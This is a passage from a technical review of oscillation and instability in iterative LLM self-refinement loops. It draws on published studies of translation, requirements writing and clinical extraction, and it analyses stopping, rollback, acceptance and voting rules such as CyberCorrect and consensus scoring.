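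Picture puzzles give a similar result. When *AhaPro* (2026) tested Qwen 3.8 Max on rebuses, the model started with 101 correct and 101 wrong answers. After further reasoning, it corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 6 correct ones to wrong, raising its accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Rebuses require interpretation, but a solver can check a proposed solution against every part of the picture.

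Maths often needs the extra steps too. When *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) cut reasoning traces on grade-school problems after the first step, models could produce fewer than 5% of the answers they eventually got right, and accuracy rose gradually as they continued. A model can also stop too soon. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long inputs shortened models' reasoning on olympiad problems, and that adding "Wait, let's check everything again" improved their accuracy. An extraction agent reading a long patient record could likewise miss the line about the January fall by checking too little.

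In each of these cases, further reasoning could draw on something the early answer had not yet considered, such as an unfinished calculation, the question behind a reply or an unexplained part of a picture. The gains from higher reasoning effort in Ekekezie's dose example fit this pattern, because the record contained the information needed to settle the dispute. With "some", by contrast, the models had the information needed for the everyday reading from the start.

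Visible reconsideration is weak evidence that longer deliberation has displaced a good first reading. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models find the best explanation for a set of observations, found more hedging and backtracking in the middle of wrong traces than in the middle of correct ones. Lee and colleagues found more recalculation and self-contradiction in wrong maths traces, even among traces of similar length. Neither comparison shows that the reconsideration caused the errors, since a model that has already gone wrong may also backtrack more.

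More reasoning about the clinical note is worth trying if the model hasn't yet searched the rest of the record or applied the guideline. Once it has done both, thinking longer about the same sentence gives it more chances to change its reading without giving it a better basis for choosing one.

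## What has been observed in translation, specification and extraction pipelines

Translation, requirements writing and fact extraction all depend on interpreting a text, so they should show whether the failures measured on exam-style questions also occur in working pipelines. The published evidence is only partial, consisting of measurements of related things and remarks developers made in passing. Developers mostly record quality scores, edits or numbers of rounds, and no published study seems to have followed a set of ambiguous passages through several rounds and recorded the reading adopted in each.

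### Translation

The clearest report of oscillation is a developer's remark in an appendix to *MAATS* (2025). Wang, Hu and Ali compared a team of specialised translation agents with a simpler baseline, in which one model translated a text, then reviewed and corrected its translation. They found that one round of self-review was usually enough. Further rounds brought diminishing returns and sometimes oscillations, where the model changed a phrase and then changed it back. They therefore kept a single pass. They didn't report how often the oscillations occurred or whether the two versions differed in meaning or only in wording.

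Wording is a plausible explanation. In the paraphrasing experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues also scored each text's similarity to the one from two rounds before, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.86 for repeated polishing and 0.87 for translating a paragraph back and forth between two languages, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. But the score compares letters rather than meanings, and a text that had stopped changing would score 1.

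The largest set of measurements comes from literary translation. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models translate long stories in seven language pairs and revise the results up to four times. Professional translators then scored more than a million words of output from four of the models. The table shows how the scores changed when the model received only a general instruction to improve the translation.

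| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Accuracy, meaning faithfulness to the source, rose only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose first drafts were the least accurate of the four. This fits the earlier rule that when drafts are already good, revision must be much more likely to fix a wrong passage than to spoil a correct one.

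Revision did better in a side-by-side comparison, where translators preferred DeepSeek-V3's fourth revisions to its first drafts for accuracy in 50% of cases, preferred the drafts in 16%, and called the rest a tie. The preference came mostly from Spanish, where the revision won 37 of the 40 comparisons that weren't ties. In German it won 14 of 27, about what chance would give.

Tan and colleagues examined 43,631 words from DeepSeek-V3 and found that low confidence in a word during the first translation predicted edits no better than chance. This suggests that the models weren't repairing doubtful passages. After revision, the text was more probable as target-language writing but usually less probable as a translation of the source. A reviser that works this way could easily change a reading without detecting an error in it. For example, if the target language required "in March" to attach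 to either "the fall" or "started", the smoother sentence might have the wrong attachment.

In one variant, where the reviser couldn't see the source, an automatic judge's accuracy score for DeepSeek-V3 fell by 3.8 points, compared with 0.2 points when the reviser saw both texts. Fluency improved by similar amounts in both cases. The reviser in the ADK template can't see the source either.

The study doesn't report reversals, but its edit counts rule out whole translations alternating between two versions. When DeepSeek-V3 revised a sentence or so at a time, 25.4%, 27.6%, 29.9% and 29.6% of its text differed from the first draft after rounds one to four. Alternation would have brought this share back towards zero every second round. Individual phrases may still have reverted, because new edits elsewhere would hide those reversals in the total.

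### Requirements documents

Tang, Li and Runkler (2026), in *Agent4RE*, built a system that expands a short project brief into a full software specification. Before any drafting, one agent interviews another that plays the client. The interviewer decides when to stop, with a limit of ten rounds. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini-3-flash averaged about 2.5 rounds, with a standard deviation below 0.5. The four small models varied much more, and Gemma4-4B sometimes took seven rounds. Gemma4-4B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which varied the most, also produced the worst specifications on most measures.

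Tang and colleagues conclude that a stable number of interview rounds is a better sign of quality than a large number. That is hard to test with eight models, because small models may both interview erratically and write poorly. The counts also cover only interviews, so they don't show how often a model changed its assessment of a draft.

A separate comparison measured the effect of a single revision, in which one agent proposed improvements to each draft and another rewrote it. For seven of the eight models, the rewritten specifications were less similar in meaning to the human-written ones than the drafts had been, as scored by Sentence-BERT. Human ratings still rose for seven of the eight. GPT-4o's similarity score fell from 0.414 to 0.307, while its human rating rose from 2.67 to 2.82 out of 4.

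Tang and colleagues warn that less capable models may drift from the intended meaning when they revise, but the four large models' similarity scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11, while no small model's fell by more than 0.03. Similarity to one reference document is a poor guide to interpretation here, though, because many different specifications could satisfy the same short brief. A lower score might reflect a new reading of the brief, added detail or just different words.

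Human ratings were higher for all eight models when software engineers added brief comments before the rewrite than with the agents' feedback alone. The comments added information that the agents lacked, but the engineers had already seen the target, a human-written specification.

The criteria that guide the rewrite could cause trouble when the brief is unclear. The agent that proposes improvements checks whether requirements are unambiguous, and the easiest way to pass that check is to choose one reading and state it precisely. The agent would then find no ambiguity in later rounds, and the loop would settle on a choice the client never made. This is an inference, because the experiment used well-formed briefs and Tang and colleagues leave ambiguous ones to future work.

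### Rounds and self-ratings in a biomedical agent

*BioAgents* (Mehandru, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about genome analysis using Phi-3, a small language model. One agent rates each answer, and if the rating falls below a threshold, the other agents analyse the question again. Answers that took more rounds ended with lower ratings, and Mehandru and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that repeated refinement harms quality.

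The design would produce the measured correlation even if every round helped. Suppose revision stops once an answer scores at least 7 out of 10. The answer to an easy question scores 9 in the first round. The answer to a hard question scores 4, then 6, then 7, so it ends with the lower rating even though each extra round improved it. The difficulty of the question causes both the extra rounds and the lower score.

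To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare ratings for the same question after each round and put some good first answers through extra rounds. They would also need a better measure of quality, because these ratings came from the system's own small model. The result is therefore weak evidence that revision does harm, and it doesn't show whether the agents switched between readings.

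### Pronouns in free text and in multiple choice

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* comes closest to studying readings over several rounds. In DisambiguationQA, one of its two question sets, models must identify what the pronouns in a sentence refer to, and sometimes the right answer is that the sentence is ambiguous. Six models answered 120 of these questions, both in free text and by choosing from a list. They then reviewed their answers five times with no new information.

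In free text, the models changed their answers fairly often. Early changes tended to correct mistakes, while later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. In multiple choice, the models made few changes on average, so they tended to keep both right and wrong answers. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.8% in free text and fell from 49.2% to 47.5% in multiple choice.

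The averages don't show how much some models' scores changed between reviews. With the same plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B got 42 multiple-choice questions right at first and 42, 50, 42, 47 and 53 after the five reviews. At least eight answers must have changed in the second review and at least eight in the third, so choosing from a fixed list of answers doesn't guarantee stability.

The paper also prints one full sequence from Llama-3.1-8B, in which the model does oscillate between readings. An engineer and a client are discussing "his payment policy", and the next sentence begins "He informed him that he would need to make all future payments". In free text, the model first took "him" to be the client, and its answers over the next four reviews were client, engineer, client and engineer. In multiple choice, it changed its answer in the first review and then kept the new one, although its explanation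 kept changing.

A single example chosen for illustration can't show how often this happens. The paper's answer keys for the two formats also contradict each other on this sentence, so it is unclear which format ended on the better reading. The study's totals record only whether an answer was right, so they don't show changes from one wrong reading to another.

In open extraction, a model writes each fact in its own words, while closed extraction limits it to the entities and relations of an existing database. For the clinical note, a closed field might allow only a month, "not stated" or "uncertain". If the pronoun results carry over, the value in that field should change less often than free text would.

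In the two-state model, this lowers both *a* and *b*, which gives the first draft more influence on the final database entry. A closed list therefore helps most when the first draft is good. It can do harm if it has no option for uncertainty, because the model then has to guess at the start and may never revise the guess. No one has tested these predictions on extraction.

A closed vocabulary doesn't by itself determine which reading is correct, either. In *CIExMAS*, Lautenbach and Hertling describe agents that extract facts for Wikidata, a public database. One tool checks that the items in a fact are of the right type for the relation between them. A similar check on the clinical note would reject "the fall" as a start date but accept "March", even if the patient didn't start the drug then.

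Lautenbach and Hertling also gave their agents a record of recent calls, partly "to prevent looping". They saw looping as a risk, but this remark explains a design choice and includes no figures. They may have meant agents handing work back and forth, which can happen without any change in the extracted fact.

### Ten rounds without new evidence

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested repeated self-critique more directly. Three small commercial models worked through 144 sequences of ten rounds each, on arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks. In half the sequences, the models had only their own previous output. In the other half, they also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

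Without the check, the models changed their texts less and less. The average difference between successive texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. The decline was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy on the arithmetic and programming tasks stayed level or fell slightly. With the check, the texts changed 28% more in the fourth round than in the second. This shows that the outside information had an effect, but the additional changes weren't necessarily improvements.

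In these measurements, the text settled instead of visibly oscillating. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, which told the models to improve their answers without adding new information. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) also found that repeated refinement settled quickly, in what it calls a "soft fixed-point region", since exact repetition is too strict a test for ordinary language. A text could swap a few words back and forth within such a region, so the finding is compatible with cycles in wording.

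Edits can also be small while the agent is still switching between interpretations. In a two-page patient summary, replacing the start date "March" with "not stated" changes far less than 1% of the text, but it changes the reading. A developer who stops the loop when the edits become small might therefore stop it while the start date is still alternating.

### Conditions that favour switching

These results and the earlier experiments point to six conditions that make a change of reading more likely. Researchers have tested some part of each, but applying their findings to ambiguous documents is an inference in every case.

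| Condition | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched readings | Pushback changed more moral verdicts when a model's own samples disagreed | A checker's objections have the same effect on ambiguous passages, round after round |
| No new evidence between rounds | Self-critique didn't improve accuracy, and the edits shrank | Readings can keep switching because nothing settles them |
| A checker asked to find faults | Reviewers of code and translations raised more false alarms | The false alarms make readings alternate |
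| Open output | Answers about pronouns flipped more often in free text than in multiple choice | Free-text extraction switches more than choosing from a list |
| Weaker models | Small models abandoned more correct answers when challenged | They also oscillate more on ambiguous text |
| Many rounds | Late flips in free text did more harm than early ones | Long loops are more likely to end on a worse reading |

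The evidence on closely matched readings comes from Huang and Zhang's moral accounts, and it concerns how evenly a model's samples were split rather than how well the text supports each reading.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports a controlled test of fault-finding in which five models judged correct and faulty versions of more than 700 programs under three prompts. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The more demanding prompts led to more wrong judgements, often because the models rejected correct code. The third prompt required the verdict before the explanation, so a persuasive written explanation can't have led the models to reject the code, but being asked for one may have.

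Translation shows a similar effect on a larger scale. In *MAATS*, separate agents look for different kinds of error, such as accuracy, style or terminology. The agents reported 41,547 errors, compared with 9,217 from a single model reviewing its own work. They found more of the errors that human annotators had marked, but a smaller share of their reports was correct. The counts for five kinds of error imply that this share fell from 45% to 26% for GPT-4o, from 53% to 30% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 40% to 35% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o's agent for local conventions, such as date and number formats, raised 2,681 false alarms and found 34 real errors.

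Despite the extra reports, professional translators who compared English-to-Chinese output preferred GPT-4o's MAATS version to its self-reviewed one 62% of the time. An editing agent weighed all the reports and revised the text once, so the reporting agents never reviewed the new version. Running them in a loop would give each of them another chance to raise a false alarm.

Weaker models may reject too much as checkers, and they can damage good work as revisers. In *RTLReviewBench*, 94% of correct rejections overall cited the real defect, but weaker reviewers were often right to reject only because they rejected nearly everything. When Qwen2.5-14B revised translations by the stronger DeepSeek-V3, the automatic score used by Tan and colleagues fell from 85.7 to 75.9 in one round and was still 75.5 after three, which suggests one harmful step rather than oscillation. *MASA* (2025), which had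 agents translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing after its first round of refinement because it was poor at repairing formal statements.

Models of similar accuracy can still differ widely in how often they change their answers, as the comparison of GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash showed.

The effect of many rounds depends on whether a model's switching rates stay constant. DeVilling's edits shrank as the loop went on, which suggests that the chance of a switch might fall, while the experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was repeatedly asked "Are you sure?" suggests that it might rise. The two experiments used different models, prompts and tasks, and neither used ambiguous passages from real documents.

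## Detecting a cycle, stopping, and choosing which version to keep

Most of the loops described so far stop after a set number of rounds or when the checker approves, and they output the last version. To guard against switching back and forth between answers, a developer can have the loop test whether it has returned to an old answer, reject revisions that aren't improvements, or choose among all its versions at the end. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) combines several of these measures in one loop.

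### CyberCorrect step by step

CyberCorrect applies ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. After each draft, it calculates an error score between 0 and 1 without seeing the correct answer:

*s* = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × doubt + 0.25 × broken step.

The model answers the task five more times, and disagreement is the share of those answers that differ from the most common one. Doubt is 1 minus the lowest confidence the model reports for any step of its draft. The last term is 1 if the model finds a step that doesn't follow from the one before it, and 0 otherwise.

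In one of the paper's examples, a shop takes 20% off a price and then 15% off the reduced price, and the model gives the total discount as 35%. Three of the five fresh answers agreed, the model's confidence in the faulty step was 35 out of 100, and that step failed the logic check. The score was 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.64. Any score above 0.3 counts as an error, which the loop classifies as faulty arithmetic, a gap in the logic or a doubtful premise. The reviser then gets an instruction written for that type of error. Here it was to show the multiplication, and the model corrected its answer to 32%.

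The loop scores each revision and applies four rules in order:

1. If the score is within 0.05 of the previous one, return the new version as "converged".
2. If the answer matches the one from two rounds earlier and differs from the last one, return the stored version with the lowest error score.
3. If the score has risen by more than 0.1, roll back to the previous version and continue from there.
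4. After three rounds, return the current version.

A rise of between 0.05 and 0.1 triggers neither rule 1 nor rule 3, so the loop can continue from a version it has scored as worse. On rollback, the algorithm as printed restores the earlier version and its score but keeps the error type and location from the rejected version. The reviser's next instruction may therefore be to fix a fault in the rejected version.

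The printed rules may not match the program exactly. Wu and colleagues report that the discount example converged after one revision, but a corrected answer should have lowered the score by much more than 0.05, so under rule 1 the loop would have continued.

### What reduced the oscillation

Wu and colleagues tested CyberCorrect with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, most of which contained one planted error. They compared it with simply asking the model to reconsider, Self-Refine, Reflexion, and chain-of-verification, in which a model breaks its answer into smaller questions and checks each one. They also removed parts of CyberCorrect in turn.

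| Procedure | Final accuracy | Tasks where a revision raised the error score by more than 0.1 | Tasks where the answer oscillated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to reconsider | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Self-Refine | 70.3% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Reflexion | 71.9% | 16.1% | 9.8% |
| Chain-of-verification | 73.6% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| – without the error detector | 72.4% | 19.3% | 12.1% |
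| – without error-specific instructions | 74.2% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| – without the convergence rules | 76.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| – without rollback | 77.1% | 15.6% | 4.2% |

The repeated-answer test can't explain most of the drop in oscillation. It applies only after the agent has returned to an earlier answer, and by then the task already counts as oscillating. The test can therefore have determined the outcome in at most 3.6% of tasks, or about 16 of the 440.

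The rest of the drop must come from stopping sooner and causing fewer reversals. CyberCorrect averaged 2.1 rounds per task, and a loop that stops after one round cannot return to an earlier answer. Replacing CyberCorrect's instructions with generic prompts raised oscillation from 3.6% to 8.7%, even with the test for repeated answers still in place. A request to recompute step 2 gives the model little reason to change a correct answer, whereas "please reconsider" suggests that something is wrong. Rollback had almost no effect on oscillation, but it roughly halved the share of tasks in which a revision made the score much worse.

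These gains required 14.7 model calls per task, compared with 3.8 for Self-Refine. They also come from an old model and tasks with right answers. CyberCorrect repaired 78.3% of arithmetic errors but only 54.2% of false premises, which were the hardest kind of error to fix and the closest to a misreading.

### Two readings with nearly the same score

Suppose CyberCorrect processes the clinical note, and the first draft follows Reading A. The model's confidence in that reading is 45 out of 100, it finds no broken step, and three of its five fresh answers agree. The error score is 0.16 + 0.19 = 0.35, which triggers a revision. The reviser switches to Reading B, in which the model's confidence is 50. If the loop keeps the same five samples, the new score is about 0.34. The score has changed by less than 0.05, so the loop returns Reading B as converged after one round, and the test for a repeated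 answer never runs.

The disagreement term can't distinguish the two versions because it is calculated from new answers to the task, not from the draft. If the loop draws five new samples each round, as the algorithm seems to require, this term mainly adds noise. Each additional sample that agrees with the majority lowers the score by 0.08.

If a model gives Reading A 70% of the time, two sets of five samples have majorities of the same size in 37% of cases. If the rest of the score is equal, the loop returns whichever reading it has just switched to. In another 8%, the score rises by 0.16 and the loop rolls back, although neither reading has become better or worse. In the remaining 55%, the loop continues from the new reading.

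The loop tests for a repeated answer only if the score has moved by at least 0.05 in two successive rounds. Even when it does, it picks the version with the lower error score, which for a note like this one mostly reflects the model's confidence. If the model regularly misses the line about the January fall, it may well be more confident in Reading A, and the loop will then choose the wrong entry.

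A developer could fix part of this by testing for a repeated answer first. But the loop would still have to get past round 1, because no answer can return before round 2.

### Recognising a reading that comes back

CyberCorrect's two-round test would also miss the cycle A, B, C, A described earlier, so the loop would reach its cap and return A. Comparing each new reading with every earlier one catches cycles of any length. Anthropic's template keeps all the drafts, so it could support this test, but the ADK example overwrites its earlier drafts.

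A check for cycles has to compare readings, because the wording may never repeat. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o kept rewriting its own instructions even when nothing had gone wrong. Their length settled at 200 to 300 words, but each version replaced much of the vocabulary. The median vocabulary overlap between successive versions was 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 means identical. The run continued because each rewording counted as new.

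CyberCorrect avoids this problem by extracting each version's final answer before comparing. That is easy for a sum, and nearly as easy for a database field that holds either "March" or nothing. For a translated paragraph, another model would have to label which reading each version follows, and a wrong label could hide a cycle or falsely indicate one.

### Accepting only improvements

An acceptance rule that keeps the current version unless a revision is better can prevent some of these returns. Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026) used such a rule in *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* to translate theorems and proofs from ordinary language into Lean.

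Their score for a formalization *x* has two parts. Validity is 1 if Lean accepts the code and 0.001 if it doesn't. Quality is the average of three measures, estimated from yes/no judgements by GPT-4.1-mini: whether the code preserves the original's logic, whether it represents the mathematical objects correctly, and whether it is clear and concise. The score is

*J*(*x*) = validity × quality,

and a new version replaces the current one only if its *J* is strictly higher.

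If every version has a fixed score, this rule makes a cycle impossible. The loop moves from A to B only if *J*(B) > *J*(A), and returns only if *J*(A) > *J*(B). These can't both be true, and the same argument rules out longer cycles. If scores tie, the loop keeps the current version, so it would keep the first draft if two readings of the clinical note scored equally. CyberCorrect's rule for stable scores returns the newest version instead.

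Noisy judges weaken the guarantee, because a new draft based on an old reading may score higher by luck. If all versions are equally good and their scores vary independently, with no ties, the revision in round *t* beats every earlier version with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Over five rounds, the loop would accept about 1.45 replacements on average, and any of them could change the reading.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three models without the rule, each repeatedly revising its work after feedback from Lean. The table shows the average score, in percent, on 244 competition-level problems. The last column uses the best-scoring version of the model's work on each problem.

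| Model and loop | First version | After revisions 1 to 5 | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B, no rule | 32.2 | 29.5, 30.9, 31.7, 30.6, 33.1 | 44.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-8B, no rule | 39.1 | 36.0, 35.1, 34.4, 32.7, 30.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.4, no rule | 26.8 | 39.3, 42.9, 46.3, 45.9, 48.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.4, with the rule | 37.2 | 46.8, 50.3, 53.0, 54.3, 55.6 | 55.6 |

Without the rule, DeepSeek-Prover's scores fluctuated and Goedel-Prover's fell steadily, while GPT-5.4's mostly improved. The smaller models' final versions were worse than some of their earlier ones. Goedel-Prover's best versions averaged 57.5, compared with 30.7 for its last ones.

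The two GPT-5.4 rows don't isolate the rule's effect. With the rule, GPT-5.4 wrote a new formalization each round and repaired it if Lean rejected it, while without the rule it kept revising the same one. The rule also guarantees that *J* never falls, so a rising *J* is weak evidence by itself. A human expert's ratings are better evidence. The expert scored the output of a larger system that combined several small models under the same rule, and the system's overall score on these problems rose from 49.5 to 66.6 over the run.

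The total score can rise even as the formalizations lose some of the original's meaning. On ProofNet, a harder set of undergraduate mathematics, the combined system's score rose from 41.4 to 52.5 between its third and sixth versions, while its score for preserving the original's logic fell from 61.8 to 58.1. The human expert's rating of the same quality also fell, from 72.0 to 68.5. This is partly because the total gives so much weight to validity that a formalization Lean accepts outscores a faithful one Lean rejects, even if the accepted one passes only one of the nine judgements about quality.

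Extraction could easily fail in the same way. Suppose a database rejects records with an empty start date, and the acceptance rule gives heavy weight to passing that check. The loop would then fill in "March" where the nearest-event guideline requires an empty field, and the rule would prevent it from ever changing back.

### Choosing a version after the run

Developers can also let the loop finish and choose among its versions afterwards. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, compared this with intervening during the run. Their system at Massachusetts General Hospital used Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether a clinical note mentioned a symptom. After each round, the system examined its mistakes and rewrote its instructions. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes, half for developing the instructions and half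 for testing them.

The instructions swung between too strict and too loose. When the system tried to remove false alarms, it missed real cases, and when it tried to recover those cases, the false alarms came back. For brain fog after Covid, which appeared in 3% of notes, the share of real cases found moved between 100% and 0% over seven rounds. At one point, the system was 95% accurate but found none of the real cases.

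The system already had a rule that restored the previous instructions whenever performance fell on the development notes, but the swings appeared on the test notes. Cagan and colleagues therefore tried two more remedies. A guiding agent redirected the system when a round brought no improvement. A selector agent chose the version that had done best on the development notes after all seven rounds were over. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes, and both false alarms and missed cases lower F1.

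| Symptom | Last version | With guiding agent | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Choosing afterwards did better than guiding for two symptoms and equally well for the third. For brain fog, the guided instructions reached 0.47 on the development notes but found no cases in the test notes, so they had overfitted to a few examples. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's own summary, states that guiding intensified the oscillation, but the paper reports that guiding reduced oscillation on the development notes and made this overfitting worse.

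The selector picked the version from round 1 for all three symptoms, so stopping after round 1 would have given the same results. For brain fog, it missed a better version from round 2, which scored 0.44. Brain fog is so rare that 200 notes contain only about six cases, too few to rank the versions reliably.

The experiment concerns instructions rather than readings. Changing the instructions affects every note at once, and the researchers could compare versions because clinicians had already labelled the notes. A loop working on a new ambiguous passage has no such label. Where a guideline determines the correct reading, a developer could label some past passages and use them to choose the number of rounds or the checker. This would help the developer choose a better loop, but choosing between readings of a new passage would still require evidence about that passage.

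### Limits on the number of rounds

A loop also needs a fixed limit in case its other stopping rules never apply. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks an agent's source code for loops without an effective limit. The program flagged 74 possible faults in 6,549 Python agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Retry loops were the most common kind, with 17 faults, while repeated tool calls accounted for 16 and conversations between agents for 14.

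In one project, the agent asks a model for a plan and tries again if the program can't read the plan or rejects it. The agent doesn't count its attempts, so the loop can run indefinitely if the model keeps producing unusable plans. In 26 of the 68 faults, the loop relied on the model's output to end it, as Anthropic's template does.

A limit also has to apply to the revision loop itself. If a checker may take at most ten steps per review but nothing limits the number of reviews, the agent can still keep revising forever.

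Hou and colleagues looked for faults visible in the structure of the code and left out loops that merely fail to make progress, so the scan doesn't measure oscillation. An agent that switched readings every round would pass if it stopped after five rounds. A cap on rounds ends the switching but is a poor way to choose between the readings, because the agent can return a different one depending on whether the cap is odd or even.

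Designers must also choose what an agent does when it reaches the cap. *Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs experiments and writes research papers. It sometimes kept revising an idea that its own results didn't support. The researchers limited it to seven cycles of experiment, critique and revision, after which it writes a failure report and starts on another idea. An extraction agent could similarly report that it hadn't settled the start date, instead of returning its last guess.

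Spark-to-Paper also ends its manuscript reviews when a round produces no new objection that both quotes the passage it challenges and survives an attempt to refute it. Blinded raters judged 42 of 57 sampled objections to be real problems. Applied to the clinical note, this rule would let the checker object once to Reading A and once to Reading B. The loop would then stop, provided the system recognised reworded objections as repeats.

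### Stopping early

In principle, a loop should stop when another round is expected to gain less than it costs. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked this out for programs scored from 0 to 1 on correctness, speed and memory use. Their loop keeps the best program so far, so the score never falls. If a perfect program is worth a dollar more than a useless one and a round costs one cent, another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to add more than 0.01 to the score. In trials with three models on 50 tasks, most of the improvement came in the first three or four of ten rounds.

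The calculation works because running a program gives a score from outside the model. A translation or an extracted date usually has no such score, and Liu and Meng's threshold for another round also requires known correct answers. Developers can instead end the revisions when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* recommends this after finding no persistent oscillation when models repeatedly refined scientific abstracts.

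Shrivastava (2026) tested such a rule in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*. A small Llama model wrote and criticised answers to 60 questions that required facts from several documents. After each round, the loop converted the draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and it stopped once those numbers had changed very little twice in a row. It ran for an average of 3.9 rounds instead of six and used 38% fewer tokens, with no detectable loss of quality. Keeping only the first draft used 86% fewer tokens, also with no detectable loss. Waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens, because every run went to the six-round limit.

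Choosing the best-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average quality score by 0.115, far more than any of the stopping rules did. Part of that gain is probably luck, since the highest of several noisy scores will be high even if the drafts are equally good. A working loop also couldn't choose drafts this way, because the scores came from a judge that saw the correct answers. Still, the contrast shows that stopping rules give little information about quality. If two successive versions of the clinical record both contain "March", the loop can skip the remaining rounds, but the agreement doesn't show that the patient started the drug in March.

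Each extra attempt also brings a smaller gain when a checker keeps rejecting the output. Dixit (2026), in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, gave an agent up to five attempts to edit or analyse images. Its cumulative success rate rose from about 62% to 70% on the second attempt and 75% on the third, then reached only 79% by the fifth. The paper's separate figure for repaired failures, 25% to 33%, implies a smaller total gain than these rates do. In about 18% of the failures, the instruction was ambiguous and the checker had rejected several plausible results, and the agent couldn't find out which one the user wanted by trying again.

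## Keeping the ambiguity visible: independent samples, interpretation rules, questions and abstention

Stopping rules and rollback choose among the drafts a loop has produced, but they add no reason to prefer one reading over another. To deal with the ambiguity itself, an agent can take a vote among independent drafts, follow a rule that fixes the interpretation in advance, ask someone what the text means, or leave the question open in its output.

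### Independent samples and voting

With independent samples, the model interprets the source from scratch each time, without access to its other answers, so no earlier draft can cause it to reverse its reading. The agent then counts the readings and keeps the most common one.

If each of five samples follows Reading A of the clinical note with probability 0.7, the chance that at least three do so is

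10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Five rounds of fresh redrafting would produce five drafts but leave A at 70%, because the loop keeps only the last draft.

The vote helps only if the more frequent reading is also the one more likely to be correct. If the correct reading appears in 40% of samples, a majority vote over five samples picks it 32% of the time, and a vote over 25 samples picks it only about 15%. If the model usually overlooks the line about the January fall, voting makes that mistake more consistent.

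The split in the votes can be more useful than the winning reading. If samples split 70/30 between two readings, a set of five will include both 83% of the time, and the agent can use that disagreement as a sign that the passage may need attention. But if 95% of samples share a misreading, all five will agree on it 77% of the time, and the agent will get no warning.

*A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Elhuyar, a system that collects measurements from scientific papers. Elhuyar uses consensus scoring: it runs the same extraction several times and scores each value by the number of runs that return it. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini processed 64 papers on irradiated metals with ten runs per extraction, and the system discarded values that appeared only once or twice. It is designed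 to send values with scores of 3 to 5 to a person and can accept higher-scoring values without a check.

Fourteen measurements from five papers passed the filter, 12 of them with scores above 5. The researchers checked every value that scored above 3 and found no errors, but this doesn't show how much the scoring helped. They describe using invented papers to compare runs with and without scoring, though they give no figures for the difference. They also don't report how many correct values the filter rejected.

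A number that appears in only one run out of ten is often made up, but a minority reading of an ambiguous sentence may be defensible. Suppose Elhuyar's thresholds were applied to the clinical note, where 30% of samples give "March" as the start date. Depending on which samples it happened to draw, the system would discard "March" 38% of the time, send it to a person 57% of the time and accept it 5% of the time.

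Some of Elhuyar's agreement may also come from its prompt, which includes instructions to treat "room temperature" as 20°C and to take the midpoint of a range. Without them, runs could have extracted different numbers from the same words.

### Rules that fix the reading in advance

The simplest rule is to replace a phrase whose meaning changes between stages with one whose meaning stays fixed. In Ekekezie's dose dispute, an instruction to name "the dose the patient was taking just before this change" would have left less to argue about. A developer can also write "the source document" or "draft 1" instead of "the original", and use the same words in every role's prompt.

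Nobody can foresee every unclear phrase, so courts also rely on canons of construction, which are general principles for reading statutes. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether these canons make models more consistent. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models, then had five open-weight models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

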